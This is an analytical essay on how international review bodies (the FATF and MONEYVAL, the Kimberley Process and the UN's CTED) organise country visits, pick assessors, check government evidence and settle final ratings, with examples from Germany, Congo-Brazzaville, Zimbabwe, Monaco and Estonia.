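A government can delay a CTED visit without refusing it. In the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's 2020 letter, CTED explains that late consent makes it hard to prepare a programme and bring in experts from other agencies, and that it sometimes has to move the visit to the following year. The outline of the procedure sets no deadline for an answer and no penalty for not answering. This is odd when the underlying duties bind every UN member, but the Committee's *Procedures for CTC Visits to Member States* shows that visits have required consent from the start.

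A host that agrees to a visit can still influence what the team sees. The early procedures told CTED to consult the government about the visit's dates, scope and programme, which agencies to meet and how senior the officials should be. The 2005 framework added that the two sides should agree on trips to places such as border posts before the visit, which leaves little room for surprise. Meetings with independent experts also depend on the host, because resolution 2395 of 2017 provides for CTED to consult people from civil society, universities and business "at the behest of" the state under assessment. The team did meet civil society groups in Tajikistan, but a government could avoid such meetings by not asking for them.

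Reviewers have some ways round these limits. The procedure for desk assessments does not require the state's consent, so CTED can still examine a country that refuses a visit. Experts from Interpol or a regional body may know things about the host that it has not volunteered. The team can also object to a weak programme, since under the 2005 framework it should meet the people who run each service from day to day. A follow-up visit gives it another chance to see what it missed. The team still cannot get into a prison or a police database that the government wants to keep closed.

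Many countries probably lose little by consenting to a visit. CTED reports that some governments regard a visit as a free audit, and a government that hopes for equipment or training has good reason to show its weak points. Governments that have something to hide and want no help have the most to lose. They are also the most likely to go unvisited, so the picture CTED has built from its visits may be somewhat too favourable.

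The FATF's assessors can't make a ministry hand over its files. But missing evidence counts against a country, so an official who withholds figures or avoids a meeting risks lowering the country's public rating. A host country loses very little if a meeting is missing from the programme for a CTED visit.

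## Choosing assessors and keeping them independent

Assessors need to know enough about a foreign country's banks, courts or mines to criticise them, and to feel free to do so. The FATF borrows officials from its members for each evaluation. The Kimberley Process relies on volunteers from governments, the diamond industry and civil society. CTED sends permanent UN staff and invites partner organisations to join them.

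### The FATF's borrowed officials

An FATF team usually has five or six assessors, most of them from FATF members, and must include legal, financial and law enforcement experts. Each assessor leads on the subjects they know best, but the whole team is responsible for the report. After the visit, the assessors draft the report and attend the Plenary that discusses it. Most assessors still have jobs at home, so the regional body MONEYVAL tells governments to manage their assessors' normal workload.

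Governments volunteer their experts, and the FATF's President confirms the team through the secretariat, normally at least seven months before the visit. As of October 2024, the FATF's procedures listed selection criteria including experience, language, how well candidates did in the training course that every assessor must complete, and whether they can "communicate with diplomatic sensitivity".

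The assessed country has no say in choosing its assessors, according to the FATF. The main exception is that the secretariat needs the country's consent to add experts from a regional body, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) or the World Bank. The FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023) requires regional bodies to follow a common core of rules but lets them vary some arrangements. MONEYVAL's *Revised Rules of procedure For the 6th round of mutual evaluations* (2026), for example, allow a country to make a "principled and reasoned objection" to an assessor, after which the secretariat may propose someone else. The right to object could protect a small country from an assessor whose government is in a dispute with it. A country could also try to use that right against an assessor with a reputation for toughness, though it would have to give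 an acceptable reason.

The assessors' home governments make the largest contribution, which is the assessors' time. The host provides an office and interpreters. It must also guard against listening devices in the rooms where the assessors deliberate, which is awkward because the host has the most interest in hearing what they say.

Before they see confidential documents, assessors sign an agreement that requires them to disclose any potential bias or conflict with their professional or private interests. This should reveal whether an assessor used to work for a bank in the assessed country. It is less likely to reveal the interests of the assessor's government, because an official whose country competes with the assessed one for foreign deposits may have no personal conflict to declare.

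MONEYVAL's rules address some of these wider interests. If two members are being evaluated at the same time, the secretariat should avoid putting assessors from each on the other's team. Officials of the assessed country must not try to influence an assessor through the assessor's superiors at home, and any contact during the evaluation must go through the secretariat or take place in its presence.

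Harsh assessors still take a risk. The secretariat tells the assessed country which assessor leads on each subject, so a government unhappy with its rating for bank supervision knows whom to blame. Confidential deliberations and a joint report give the assessors some protection, but they return to jobs in governments that deal with the assessed country on many other matters and will face evaluations of their own. Their ministries also decide on their promotions. The FATF has little authority over assessors, so if one misses a deadline, its President can only raise the matter with the head of that assessor's national delegation.

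### The duty to supply assessors

Mutual evaluation works only if members supply roughly as many assessors as they use. Each evaluation needs five or six, so the average member must supply about that many over a full cycle. Members must also supply reviewers, normally three per evaluation, who check the draft's quality and come from different countries than the assessors.

In an April draft of its procedures, the FATF (2022) provisionally set the number of assessors at nine from each of the largest countries and at least five from each of the others. The October 2024 text instead refers to a formula, set by the Plenary, that counts reviewers and follow-up experts as well as assessors. The secretariat gives each member a non-binding target every two years and reports on progress to the Plenary at least once a year.

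Under the October 2024 text, members that have not met their minimum by the end of the round in June 2031 must pay a charge reflecting the value of the staff they did not provide. The Plenary can also suspend or withdraw the membership of a member that seriously or continuously fails to meet its basic commitments. The FATF (2022) adopted these procedures for the current round and amended them again in June 2026.

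The charge is a mild penalty. It comes up to seven years after the shortage began, and it costs a government about as much as supplying assessors would have. A rich country might well prefer paying it to losing a good prosecutor for much of a year. The yearly report to the Plenary may do more, because it identifies the members that are falling behind while they still have time to send an assessor.

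Under MONEYVAL's simpler rule, each member must provide experts for at least three evaluations in the current round. In exceptional cases, a member can instead pay the cost of recruiting, training and using replacements.

### The Kimberley Process's volunteers

Every year the Kimberley Process invites its participants and observers to nominate experts. According to Benson, nominees must know the scheme's rules, have technical expertise and have worked on applying the rules in a producing or trading country. A team usually has five members. The leader should have taken part in earlier visits and, ideally, speak the host's official language.

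No participant or observer may send more than two people, though two is still 40% of a normal team. Members are supposed to act in a professional capacity, not for the government or organisation that sent them. This is hard for an industry expert whose employer buys diamonds from the host. Campaigners don't risk losing business, but they may have other reasons to be cautious. The scheme encourages experts from the host's region to take part, and a campaigner from a neighbouring country may have to keep working under governments that resent criticism.

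The volunteers' time comes from their governments and organisations, and a large trade association can spare it more easily than a small campaign group. According to the World Diamond Council's *A work in progress*, negotiators in the reform talks that ended in 2019 considered a fund to help poorer countries and civil society take part in the scheme. A host that dislikes a proposed team can delay its invitation.

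For years these volunteers had little professional support. The scheme's 2002 founding document mentioned the need for effective administrative support, but the Plenary did not set up a committee to explore options until 2010. The World Diamond Council's *the band aid solution that kept going for 11 years* blames the scheme's informal structure and politicised decision-making.

Civil society can also be heavily outnumbered in the working group that monitors compliance. According to the summary in the Kimberley Process' *Working Groups*, eleven governments, one campaigning organisation and the World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, joined one of the group's conference calls in July 2012. The group discussed the timing of reviews of Canada and the United States, which were both on the call.

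### CTED's permanent staff

CTED's experts are UN employees, paid from the UN's budget. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General appoints them and they may not take instructions from any government. When they finish a report, they do not return to a ministry that has its own dealings with the state they criticised.

The partner organisations bring specialists that CTED's small permanent staff lacks. In Tajikistan these specialists outnumbered CTED's own experts. Some partners also run aid and training programmes, so they may want to stay on good terms with the host after the visit. A state that objects to the team can refuse the whole visit, which is much cruder than giving reasons for objecting to one person, as states can under MONEYVAL.

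CTED's staff face pressure from the governments they report to. The Committee's fifteen members can amend a visit report, and as the Security Council they also decide whether to renew CTED's mandate. The state under assessment may be one of the fifteen or a close ally of one. CTED's experts therefore have a reason to leave out anything they expect the Committee to remove.

| | FATF | Kimberley Process | CTED |
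|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Home governments supply the assessors' time; the host provides an office and interpreters | The volunteers' governments and organisations supply their time | The UN budget pays the permanent staff |
| **Who selects** | The President, through the secretariat, from trained experts | Organisers choose from experts nominated by participants and observers | The UN hires the staff; CTED invites partners |
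| **Can the state object?** | Only to experts from certain outside bodies; MONEYVAL allows reasoned objections | It can delay its invitation | It can refuse or delay the visit |
| **Risk of being harsh** | Trouble with the assessor's own government, or a harsh evaluation in return | Damage to business or political ties with the host | Changes by the Committee; weaker support for CTED's mandate |

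### Assessors who serve only once

Borrowed officials often lack experience of assessing. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014), in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*, studied the FATF's third round of evaluations (2003 to 2012), focusing on those led by the IMF. They conducted more than 65 interviews in the IMF's legal department and spoke to senior FATF officials. They read the IMF's reports on 11 countries and interviewed the assessors. Four of the countries, Armenia, Germany, Mauritius and the Netherlands, let them see confidential correspondence and drafts, and they visited all but Armenia.

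Halliday and colleagues found that assessors very often took part in only one evaluation. Country officials and IMF staff told them that these one-time assessors caused more than their share of problems, because they did too little of the work and what they did was uneven in quality. The researchers saw a tension between competence and the principle that peers should do the assessing.

They also cite a figure of 80% for assessors who served only once, but they heard it informally and warn that the countries they studied closely were not representative. The IMF used its own staff and consultants for its assessments, so its employees were criticising a rival method. Even so, a figure near 80% would mean that first-time assessors filled most places on the teams. If 80 of every 100 assessors served once and the other 20 served three times each, they would fill 140 places, and 100 of those (71%)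 would go to someone on a first evaluation.

Assessors' work has since become harder because they now have to rate effectiveness, which, as the study predicted, takes more judgement than checking laws. The FATF has responded partly through how it selects assessors. Under its October 2024 procedures, it considers candidates' experience and training results and expects the head of their delegation to support the time commitment. MONEYVAL keeps a pool of up to five experienced volunteers, called scientific experts, who advise its Plenary and can also serve as assessors.

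The rules on experience are still weak. Both the FATF and MONEYVAL ask for just one assessor per team who has done an evaluation before, and only "to the extent possible". A team of six could therefore include five beginners and still meet the standard. Requiring members to supply assessors does not necessarily help either, because a MONEYVAL member can send a different person to each of the three evaluations it must take part in.

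### Borrowed officials or permanent staff

The case for borrowed officials is that they do the same work at home. A prosecutor knows why money-laundering cases collapse, and a bank supervisor can probably tell a serious inspection from one done for show. They also take what they learn back to their own ministries. Permanent staff may lose touch with daily practice, but they assess many more countries and can remember how a similar problem turned out elsewhere.

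The FATF's secretariat supplies some of this memory. It advises assessors on how the Plenary has interpreted the standard and checks that evidence supports their analysis. Less experienced teams are likely to rely more on this advice, which gives the secretariat more influence and may make the evaluation less of a peer review than it appears.

Neither kind of assessor escapes politics. Some assessors told Halliday and colleagues that FATF and regional plenaries had set aside their professional judgement for political reasons. But the pressures on a team of borrowed officials come from several governments, which rarely want the same thing, so one assessor's bias may run into another's. CTED's experts all answer to the same Committee. If they soften their reports to suit it, they will tend to do so in the same direction every time, and experience will only make them better at guessing what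 it will accept. (Mixed teams offer less protection when every assessor's government is afraid of offending the same powerful state.)

Borrowed officials therefore seem the better choice for judging governments, provided that more of them serve twice. The FATF could require two experienced assessors on every team or give members extra credit for sending someone back. CTED's dependence on the Committee is much harder to fix, because the governments that hold control would have to give it up. The two approaches can also be combined. The FATF's procedures allow it to consider, case by case, adding a CTED expert to an evaluation team if CTED offers the same in return.

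## Checking what governments say: official data, civil society and industry

Most of the evidence in a review comes from the government being assessed. The police hold the case files, the courts hold the judgments, and the regulators know which banks they have inspected. A visiting team can ask questions, compare the answers and talk to people outside the government.

### How a country makes its case

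In an FATF evaluation the country has the burden of proof, so it has to produce the documents. Under the October 2024 procedures, the FATF expects the first batch seven months before the assessors visit. This batch includes the country's account of its own risks and a questionnaire on each Recommendation the assessors will re-examine. The country also supplies its laws, in the original and in the language of the evaluation. About four months before the visit, it explains how well its system achieves each outcome, with statistics and examples. The assessors send preliminary findings and further questions, which the country should answer at least six weeks before the visit.

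A country gains little by missing its deadlines, because the FATF can postpone the report and publicise the delay, or the assessors can finish the report with the information they have.

Other governments can check a country's claims about how well it cooperates with them. Before the visit, the FATF invites its members to describe that cooperation, with good and bad examples. The assessors also approach particular countries, such as a neighbour whose customs officers work on the other side of the same border. Their comments can reveal, for example, that a government that claims to answer every request for evidence promptly has left several unanswered. The assessed country sees all the comments and may respond to them, which is fair but probably makes some governments reluctant to complain about a neighbour they need.

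Assessors can often learn more from individual cases than from totals. FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in Germany* (2022) describes a defendant who ran bank accounts for criminal groups, including online fraudsters. About €50 million passed through ten accounts in a year. A court sentenced the defendant to four years in prison on 136 counts of money laundering, and the authorities confiscated €50,000 of a €190,299 fee. From such a case, an assessor can see how investigators traced the money and how much of the fee they recovered. But the German authorities supplied the example, and governments are unlikely to volunteer their worst failures. Assessors could partly correct for this by asking for every case of one type from one year, including those that collapsed.

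Some governments cannot supply basic figures even if they want to. Germany could not give a full count of its money-laundering prosecutions, because prosecutors keep their records in 141 independent offices and register each case under its main offence. A case against a drug dealer who also laundered the profits might be recorded only as a drug case.

### The missing baseline

Halliday and colleagues, whose 2014 study found many first-time assessors, also concluded that the FATF's third round fell below professional standards for gathering valid and reliable evidence. Most countries had no systematic data, numerical or otherwise, that could support a defensible assessment. The researchers also noted that countries with high corruption and huge flows of illicit money had received ratings on core recommendations similar to those of much cleaner countries.

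The largest gap is that nobody has a credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, either worldwide or in a single country. The FATF tried from 1996 to 2000 to produce a properly documented figure and failed. Part of the difficulty is that definitions of laundering vary. A broad one includes a thief paying the rent with stolen cash, while a narrow one covers only attempts to hide where the money came from. The two would produce very different totals even if everyone agreed on how much criminals earned.

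Estimates of drug spending also disagree. In 2001 the White House drug policy office estimated that Americans spent $10.5 billion on marijuana in 2000. A decade later, the research team behind that estimate used essentially the same data and methods but changed some assumptions, and arrived at $25 billion for 2001. If estimates for one heavily studied drug in a rich country can more than double in this way, a national total for all criminal income is not much use for judging a government's performance.

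Without a baseline, evaluators tend to use whatever figures a country collects. The third-round report on the Netherlands had a paragraph on cannabis growing, with a graph of the nurseries that police had dismantled since 1991. The report included the graph because the police had counted the nurseries, even though cannabis growing accounted for only about 2.5% of estimated criminal proceeds (about a quarter of estimated drug revenue, which was about a tenth of the total).

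Official crime figures can also mislead evaluators who compare countries. The Netherlands records few drug offences partly because its police do not arrest people for carrying small amounts of marijuana, so its low figure reflects police policy more than drug use.

In its fourth round, which began in 2014, the FATF tried to improve matters by requiring each country to prepare a national risk assessment before the evaluation. Early assessments by Singapore and the United States mostly described laundering methods and illustrated them with cases. Japan published detailed tables of enforcement actions but treated them as a description of the crime itself. Canada and Britain did better, because they collected expert opinion methodically and used it to compare risks across sectors. The FATF's evaluation nevertheless praised Singapore's assessment too, mainly for how the government had carried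 it out.

Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, go further, calling the whole system's benefits elusive and saying that nobody has seriously measured them. This is a strong criticism of any claim that the FATF has reduced crime, but a weaker one of individual ratings, because an experienced prosecutor can tell whether investigators trace illicit funds competently without knowing how much there is in total. Even so, a fire inspector who approves a sprinkler system can rely on tests showing that sprinklers put out fires, while the 2014 study found no comparable evidence that countries which follow the FATF's standards have less money laundering.

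### A number that rises and proves little

The number of suspicious transaction reports is the most common example of a figure that measures activity. Banks and other businesses must report transactions they suspect involve criminal money. The reports go to a national financial intelligence unit, which analyses them and passes the useful ones to the police, prosecutors or other authorities.

The number of reports may rise because banks are more alert, which would be progress. It could equally rise because there is more crime, because a new law requires more reports, or because banks report anything odd to protect themselves from fines.

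Germany's experience shows how an evaluation can encourage a focus on numbers. In the third-round report on Germany, the IMF compared the country's roughly 7,000 suspicion reports a year with about 210,000 in Britain and found the German figure low. But German banks were expected to check a suspicion before reporting it, while British banks reported at a much lower level of concern. Nobody had shown which approach caught more criminals. German reports then rose from 7,349 in 2008 to 24,054 in 2014. The criticism probably contributed, though no study has isolated its effect. Some bankers later recalled the German intelligence unit complaining that the average report had become less useful.

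By the next evaluation, the number of reports was far higher, and this time the assessors looked at what happened to them. The FATF had figures from German prosecutors, who tell the financial intelligence unit how they used the information it sent them.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports filed with the intelligence unit** | 77,252 | 114,914 | 144,005 |
| **Prosecutors' feedback notices** | 14,065 | 17,565 | 12,618 |
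| **Indictments, convictions and penalty orders** | 275 | 323 | 781 |
| **Share of feedback notices with such a result** | 2% | 2% | 6.2% |

The number of reports rose by 49% between 2018 and 2019, while the share that led to an indictment, conviction or penalty order stayed at about 2%. That share tripled in 2020, but the assessors attributed the increase to fraud against emergency aid during the pandemic.

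The 2% figure has faults. The feedback may cover only money-laundering proceedings, so it could leave out reports that helped to solve a fraud or a drug case. Investigations also take years, so a notice from 2020 may concern a report from 2018. The assessors acknowledged these problems but still thought the share was low. Other evidence supported their view. Domestic authorities asked the intelligence unit for information 3,798 times in 2020, while German authorities made 304,240 enquiries through a separate system for tracing bank accounts. Police and prosecutors told the assessors that they often went directly to the banks, as they had done before the unit took its present form.

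The number of reports kept growing in 2025, rising by about 41% to 374,693, according to Boffa (2026), *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany*. Over the same period, the number of analyses that the unit sent on to other authorities fell by about 24%, to 67,024, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*. The unit says it chose to spend more time on complex, high-risk cases. That may well be true, though neither figure is enough to confirm it, and if it is, the fall in analyses sent on is better news than the rise in reports.

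Money totals can be just as unreliable. The value of the transactions that the German unit temporarily stopped rose from €18.8 million in 2024 to €751.8 million in 2025, a fortyfold increase. The number of transactions it stopped little more than doubled, from 50 to 106, and PayTechLaw notes that individual cases influenced the record. An assessor who saw only the euro total might conclude that Germany's system had changed dramatically in a year.

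### Comparing diamond statistics

Diamonds are easier to check than dirty money because they are physical goods and two governments record the same parcel. Participants in the Kimberley Process report their trade every quarter and their production every six months, in carats and dollars. Other participants can then see whether the figures are possible.

One check is simple arithmetic. A country cannot export more rough diamonds than it had in stock, mined and imported:

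**largest possible exports = opening stocks + production + imports**

Suppose a country starts the year with 10,000 carats, mines 50,000 and imports none. If it certifies exports of 200,000 carats, at least 140,000 came from somewhere it has not declared.

Another check compares export and import records for the same shipment. If one country reports sending 100,000 carats to Belgium, Belgian customs should have recorded about the same amount arriving. The average price per carat also helps, because each mining area tends to produce its own mix of sizes and qualities. A sudden rise in price can mean that a mine has reached more valuable stones, or that someone is adding stones from elsewhere.

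In 2004 a mismatch between diamond exports and production exposed the Republic of the Congo, the smaller of the two Congos. It was exporting millions of carats a year, while outside estimates put its mines' output in the tens of thousands, and it had reported no imports that could explain the difference. A review mission went to the capital, Brazzaville, and the government could not account for the stones. The Kimberley Process removed the country that July and readmitted it only in 2007. Many of the diamonds had probably crossed the river from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the world's largest producers by volume.

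The Brazzaville figures were easy to catch because they were plainly implausible. If smugglers had taken the same stones into a country that already mined tens of millions of carats, the increase might have looked like a good year's mining. Small gaps between export and import figures are also hard to interpret, because a parcel that leaves in December may arrive in January, and two customs services may value it differently.

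Statistics also cannot reveal a trade that nobody records. Venezuela stopped certifying diamond exports in 2005, but its miners kept digging. If the stones travel without papers, other countries record no imports from Venezuela, so their figures match its zero exports. Partnership Africa Canada, a campaign group later renamed IMPACT, exposed the smuggling in 2006 by sending researchers to the mining areas.

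Comparison therefore works best when a government certifies diamonds it cannot account for, and is much less useful when it lets diamonds leave without a certificate. Even this limited check requires a second, independent record of the same event. Figures on suspicious transactions lack such a record, and AI developers' figures about their own systems would often lack one too.

### Civil society in the diamond scheme

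In 1998, the British group Global Witness published research on how diamonds paid for the Angolan rebels' war. Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada were among the campaign groups that helped negotiate the Kimberley Process, and both became non-voting observers.

Campaign groups mainly contribute information from places that officials seldom visit. A campaigner who knows the miners can ask what a buyer pays for a stone without papers, or which soldiers take a share. Local people may tell a trusted group things they would not tell a ministry. But sharing information is risky, as the 2010 arrest of a Zimbabwean researcher showed.

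Both founding groups eventually left. Global Witness withdrew in December 2011, shortly after the scheme allowed exports from Zimbabwe's Marange fields. It argued that governments had failed to address violence in those fields, Venezuela's open breaches of the rules and the trade in conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire. IMPACT left in December 2017, objecting to weak national controls and the narrow definition of a conflict diamond. It argued that the certificates gave buyers false confidence about where their stones came from.

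Both groups left because they had concluded that their presence made the scheme look more credible than it was, and that they could no longer change it from within. A group that leaves can criticise the scheme without seeming to endorse it, but it loses access to review reports that the public rarely sees and the chance to question governments directly. The departures embarrassed the scheme but did not produce the reforms that the two groups wanted.

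Other organisations, many of them from African mining countries, stayed in the scheme and work together as the Civil Society Coalition. They often know the mining areas better than an organisation based in London could. In 2016, when the United Arab Emirates chaired the scheme, the coalition boycotted it in protest at the country's own diamond controls.

A visiting team that includes a civil society member may still not hear from the people who live near a mine. In May 2022, after the long-delayed visit to Zimbabwe, several community groups from the Chiadzwa diamond area complained that they had been shut out. Kairiza (2022), in *ZCDC shuts out community organisations from KP visit*, reports the account of Moses Mukwada, leader of the Bocha Diamond Community Trust. The state diamond company, ZCDC, had organised a meeting with the team and invited the groups. According to Mukwada, the company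 gave its own presentation, the visitors then left to see a livestock dip tank and a two-roomed house that the company had renovated, and the groups got no time to speak. He also accused the company of setting up rival community organisations to speak for it.

This account gives only one side, because neither the company's chief executive nor the leader of the visiting team had answered the newspaper's questions by the time it went to press. Mukwada wanted to tell the team that local people had gained nothing from the diamonds. The Kimberley Process's minimum requirements do not cover that complaint, so the team could have heard him and still found no breach. But the same villagers might have known who moved stones out of the area at night, and a team cannot find that out if it lets the host run its only meeting with residents. The team could easily have spent an hour with them without the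 company.

### What industry knows and what it wants

The diamond industry is the other outside check, and on technical matters it is often the best one. Experienced dealers can tell when a parcel of rough stones looks wrong for its declared origin, and they know what it should sell for. Officials who rotate between departments seldom learn to do this. Companies also hold invoices and shipping records that reviewers can compare with a government's certificates. Because traders will have to carry out any new rule the scheme adopts, it makes sense to ask them whether it will work.

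Honest traders have commercial reasons to want effective controls. Smugglers who pay no tax can undercut them, and a scandal over conflict diamonds can put buyers off legitimate diamonds too.

The same fear of scandal can also make the industry cautious. A certificate helps to sell diamonds only while customers trust it, and a harsh public finding may damage that trust faster than a quiet failure would. Suspending a large producer also cuts off supplies to cutters and dealers. The industry therefore benefits when the scheme looks strict, but can lose business when the scheme enforces its rules. Wider rules, such as those on violence by security guards, could expose companies themselves to criticism.

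Reviewers should still include the industry, because its expertise is hard to replace, but they should consider its commercial interests when weighing its evidence. A dealer's claim that a country's stones don't match its paperwork is worth taking seriously because it goes against a supplier's interests. When a trade association praises a producer's controls, it is talking about a business partner, so reviewers should look for support from someone who doesn't buy there.

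### Private meetings in FATF evaluations

The FATF hears from outsiders during the visit but gives them no permanent place like that of the Kimberley Process's observers. Its procedures list the businesses that assessors usually meet, including banks, casinos, estate agents, lawyers and dealers in precious stones. At banks and other financial firms, assessors should meet both senior executives and the compliance officers who apply the rules. The procedures also suggest that individual firms attend meetings with trade associations, which makes it harder for an association to present an idealised picture.

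A bank may hesitate to criticise its regulator while the regulator is listening. The October 2024 text therefore says that assessors should generally be able to meet firms and other non-government bodies without officials present, if there is concern that officials would inhibit the discussion. This protection is valuable, but the government drafts the programme with the secretariat, so it can influence which firms the assessors meet. A bank may also suspect that its regulator will recognise its complaint in the final report.

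Assessors can learn things from such conversations that statistics don't show. German notaries and lawyers said that in practice they reported a client only if they knew that money laundering or terrorist financing was involved. That is a much higher standard than suspicion, and it helps explain why Germany introduced a rule in 2020 requiring them to report property deals that show specified warning signs. The new rule contributed to the rise in reports, but an assessor who saw only the totals might have thought the lawyers had become more vigilant.

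Businesses also have their own interests. A bank, for example, wants to appear careful and to do less paperwork. Its complaint that a rule is useless may be correct, but the assessors also need to hear from the police.

Civil society has a smaller part in the programme. The FATF's list mentions "reputable academics" and civil society only under other bodies that may be relevant, so a government can arrange a full set of meetings that barely includes them. Yet charities can describe how rules on terrorist financing are misused to restrict lawful organisations, a harm that officials have little reason to report. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society* says that much of the documented suppression happens after the evaluation, when governments are under pressure to correct their faults. In June 2025 the FATF adopted procedures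 to address such unintended harm during follow-up, including for countries in the grey-list process, which gives charities a reason to keep monitoring after the assessors leave.

### CTED's contacts with civil society

CTED needs sources outside government at least as much as the FATF does, because a government's account of its counter-terrorism work is unlikely to mention people it has wrongly detained. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups may know about them. CTED also consults academics through the Global Research Network it set up in 2015, and can learn about new threats from them without asking any state's permission.

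That research is useful background, but it can't replace a conversation with a defence lawyer in the country under assessment. During a visit, such meetings depend on the host government. A government on good terms with its critics can easily include them. Where the law defines terrorism so broadly that it covers peaceful opposition, the critics most worth hearing may be in prison, or may reasonably fear being imprisoned for meeting the UN. CTED can raise the problem with the government, but it cannot protect a witness after its team leaves.

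## Who decides the final findings and ratings

An FATF team spends the last two or three days of a country visit agreeing on preliminary ratings, and it gives the government a written summary of its main findings at the closing meeting. The ratings become final more than six months later. Until then, the country, outside reviewers and every other member can argue for changes.

### From the visit to the Plenary

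Under the FATF's October 2024 procedures, at least 29 weeks must pass between the end of the visit and the Plenary debate, except in rare cases where the country agrees to less time. (An April 2022 draft set the minimum at 27 weeks.) The shortest normal timetable looks roughly like this:

| Time after the visit | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Weeks 1–5** | The assessors write a first draft, with ratings and a list of Key Recommended Actions |
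| **Weeks 6–9** | The country comments |
| **Weeks 10–13** | The assessors write a second draft |
| **Weeks 14–16** | Outside reviewers and the country comment on the second draft |
| **By week 20** | The assessors and the country meet face to face |
| **Week 23** | All members receive the revised draft and have two weeks to comment |
| **Week 27** | Members receive the final list of disputed issues |
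| **Week 29** | A working group debates these issues, followed by the Plenary |

The outside reviewers check whether the evidence supports the ratings and whether the assessors have applied the standard as the FATF did in earlier reports. They cannot change the text. The assessors decide what to do about the reviewers' comments, but must respond to every substantive one and tell the Plenary what they changed as a result. The country also sees the comments, so if a reviewer finds a rating too harsh, the government can use that to argue against it.

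The assessors also have to explain to the country how they used the information it sent. If they refuse to change their minds on a point, they should tell the country why.

At the face-to-face meeting, the two sides try to settle their remaining disagreements. Latvia's meeting lasted three days in April 2025. The Council of Europe's *MONEYVAL continues the evaluation process of Latvia* (2025) calls it a final opportunity to exchange views on the draft before the Plenary. The Plenary opened eight weeks later, just under 30 weeks after the visit ended, according to the timeline in FIU Latvia's *MONEYVAL evaluation report*.

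The FATF's Evaluations and Compliance Group prepares the Plenary's debates on these reports. Its co-chairs usually attend the face-to-face meeting and later draw up the list of disputed issues, normally five and never more than seven. They should consider what the country and the other delegations most want to discuss. Where possible, the secretariat staff who helped write the report should not help choose the issues.

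Because a report has 51 ratings, the Plenary does not debate most of them. If the working group settles an issue by consensus, the Plenary receives the result for information only. The Plenary spends three to four hours on the remaining issues. The assessors present their findings, the country makes a short statement, and the members discuss these issues and the Key Recommended Actions.

### The consensus rule

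The assessors alone decide the text and the proposed ratings until the Plenary meets. After that, as the FATF explains, the members can overrule them only by consensus, so the assessors' draft stands if the members can't agree. The assessed country has no vote.

On paper, the consensus rule protects assessors well, because one determined opponent can stop a country from getting a better rating. A member that finds a rating too generous also needs consensus to lower it.

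The adopted report belongs to the FATF, not to the assessors who wrote it. The Plenary decides the final wording, though it should carefully consider the views of both the assessors and the country. If it rejects part of the text or does not adopt the report, the assessors, the country and the secretariat prepare amendments together. The Plenary can adopt the report subject to those changes or, if they are large, postpone adoption to its next meeting. A report can therefore carry the names of assessors who argued against one of its ratings.

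After a report is adopted, members of the wider FATF network can still object during a final check on quality and consistency. Publication usually follows about two months after the Plenary, but Latvia's report took eight. According to MONEYVAL's *70th Plenary Meeting* (2025), two FATF delegations had raised concerns about the outcome on confiscation, and the report was still unpublished that December. It came out on 19 February 2026, as eucrim's *MONEYVAL Sixth Round Mutual Evaluation Report on Latvia* notes.

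### Ratings raised and lowered

The FATF's procedures make drafts, comments and internal deliberations confidential, and its public statements generally announce only the outcome. After the June 2026 Plenary, for example, the FATF (2026) announced that members had adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye. Outsiders therefore can't count how often members overrule the assessors, or in which direction. They also can't see which governments spoke in support of which others, so they can't check whether countries with powerful allies win more of their arguments.

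MONEYVAL's procedures are much the same as the FATF's, and the published records of its Plenary meetings are the best available guide to how the consensus rule works. But many of MONEYVAL's members are small European states, which may behave differently from the FATF's larger members.

The records of three meetings, MONEYVAL's *63rd Plenary Meeting* (2022), MONEYVAL's *64th Plenary Meeting* (2023) and the one from December 2025, cover five evaluations. The main disputes over ratings were these:

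| Country and subject | Assessors' rating | Final rating | Who took which side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bulgaria:** use of financial intelligence | Low | Low | Ten delegations for raising it; Germany, Israel, the UK, the US and France against |
| **Bulgaria:** keeping funds from terrorists | Low | Moderate | Eight for raising it |
| **Bulgaria:** rules on financial supervision | Partially compliant | Partially compliant | Romania and Cyprus for raising it; the US against |
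| **Liechtenstein:** understanding of risk | Substantial | Substantial | Eleven for keeping it; Germany, Israel and France doubtful |
| **Estonia:** international cooperation | Moderate | Substantial | Settled in the working group |
| **Estonia:** use of financial intelligence | Moderate | Substantial (implied by the changed text) | Fifteen for raising it; the UK against |
| **Monaco:** international cooperation | Low | Moderate | Eight for raising it |
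| **Monaco:** law on terrorist financing | Compliant | Largely compliant | Settled in the working group |
| **Serbia:** law on confiscation | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Not recorded |

The five reports contain 255 ratings, of which the members raised four and lowered two. The four raised ratings were for effectiveness, and the two lowered ones were for technical compliance. With so few cases this could be chance, but the pattern makes sense. If a law lacks a required provision, a friendly delegation can do little to raise the rating, whereas almost any country can make some case for its results.

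In one such argument, Monaco's delegation pointed out that only five of 502 foreign requests for legal assistance had led to an appeal in the country's courts, under a law that Monaco had repealed a week before the Plenary. The assessors replied that those five concerned large and complex cases. Monaco's police had done the work in all of them, but the foreign authorities had received none of the results. The assessors also objected that Monaco's financial intelligence unit could take more than 60 days to complete an answer.

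Eight delegations supported Monaco, partly because it had given them good information in the past. Their experience is real evidence, but governments should provide it before the visit, when assessors can compare it with the experience of countries still waiting for an answer. The delegations also argued that a problem with extradition came from how Monaco's courts interpreted the law, not from the law itself. That is a weak reason to raise an effectiveness rating, because the foreign prosecutor doesn't get the suspect in either case.

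Estonia compared its figures on financial intelligence with those in reports on New Zealand, Finland and the Netherlands. The FATF's representatives warned against judging by a single statistic. The assessors were worried about the poor quality of the reports that businesses filed and about an intelligence unit that relied on the police to pick its targets. Only the UK backed the assessors, and its objection was not enough to keep the draft rating of moderate. The Plenary changed "major improvements" in the text to "moderate improvements", which is how the methodology describes a substantial rating.

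The UK presumably chose not to insist. In practice, consensus seems to mean that nobody is willing to keep objecting once the general view of the meeting is clear. During the debate on Liechtenstein, Israel and France shared Germany's doubts about a substantial rating but said they did not want to block the emerging consensus.

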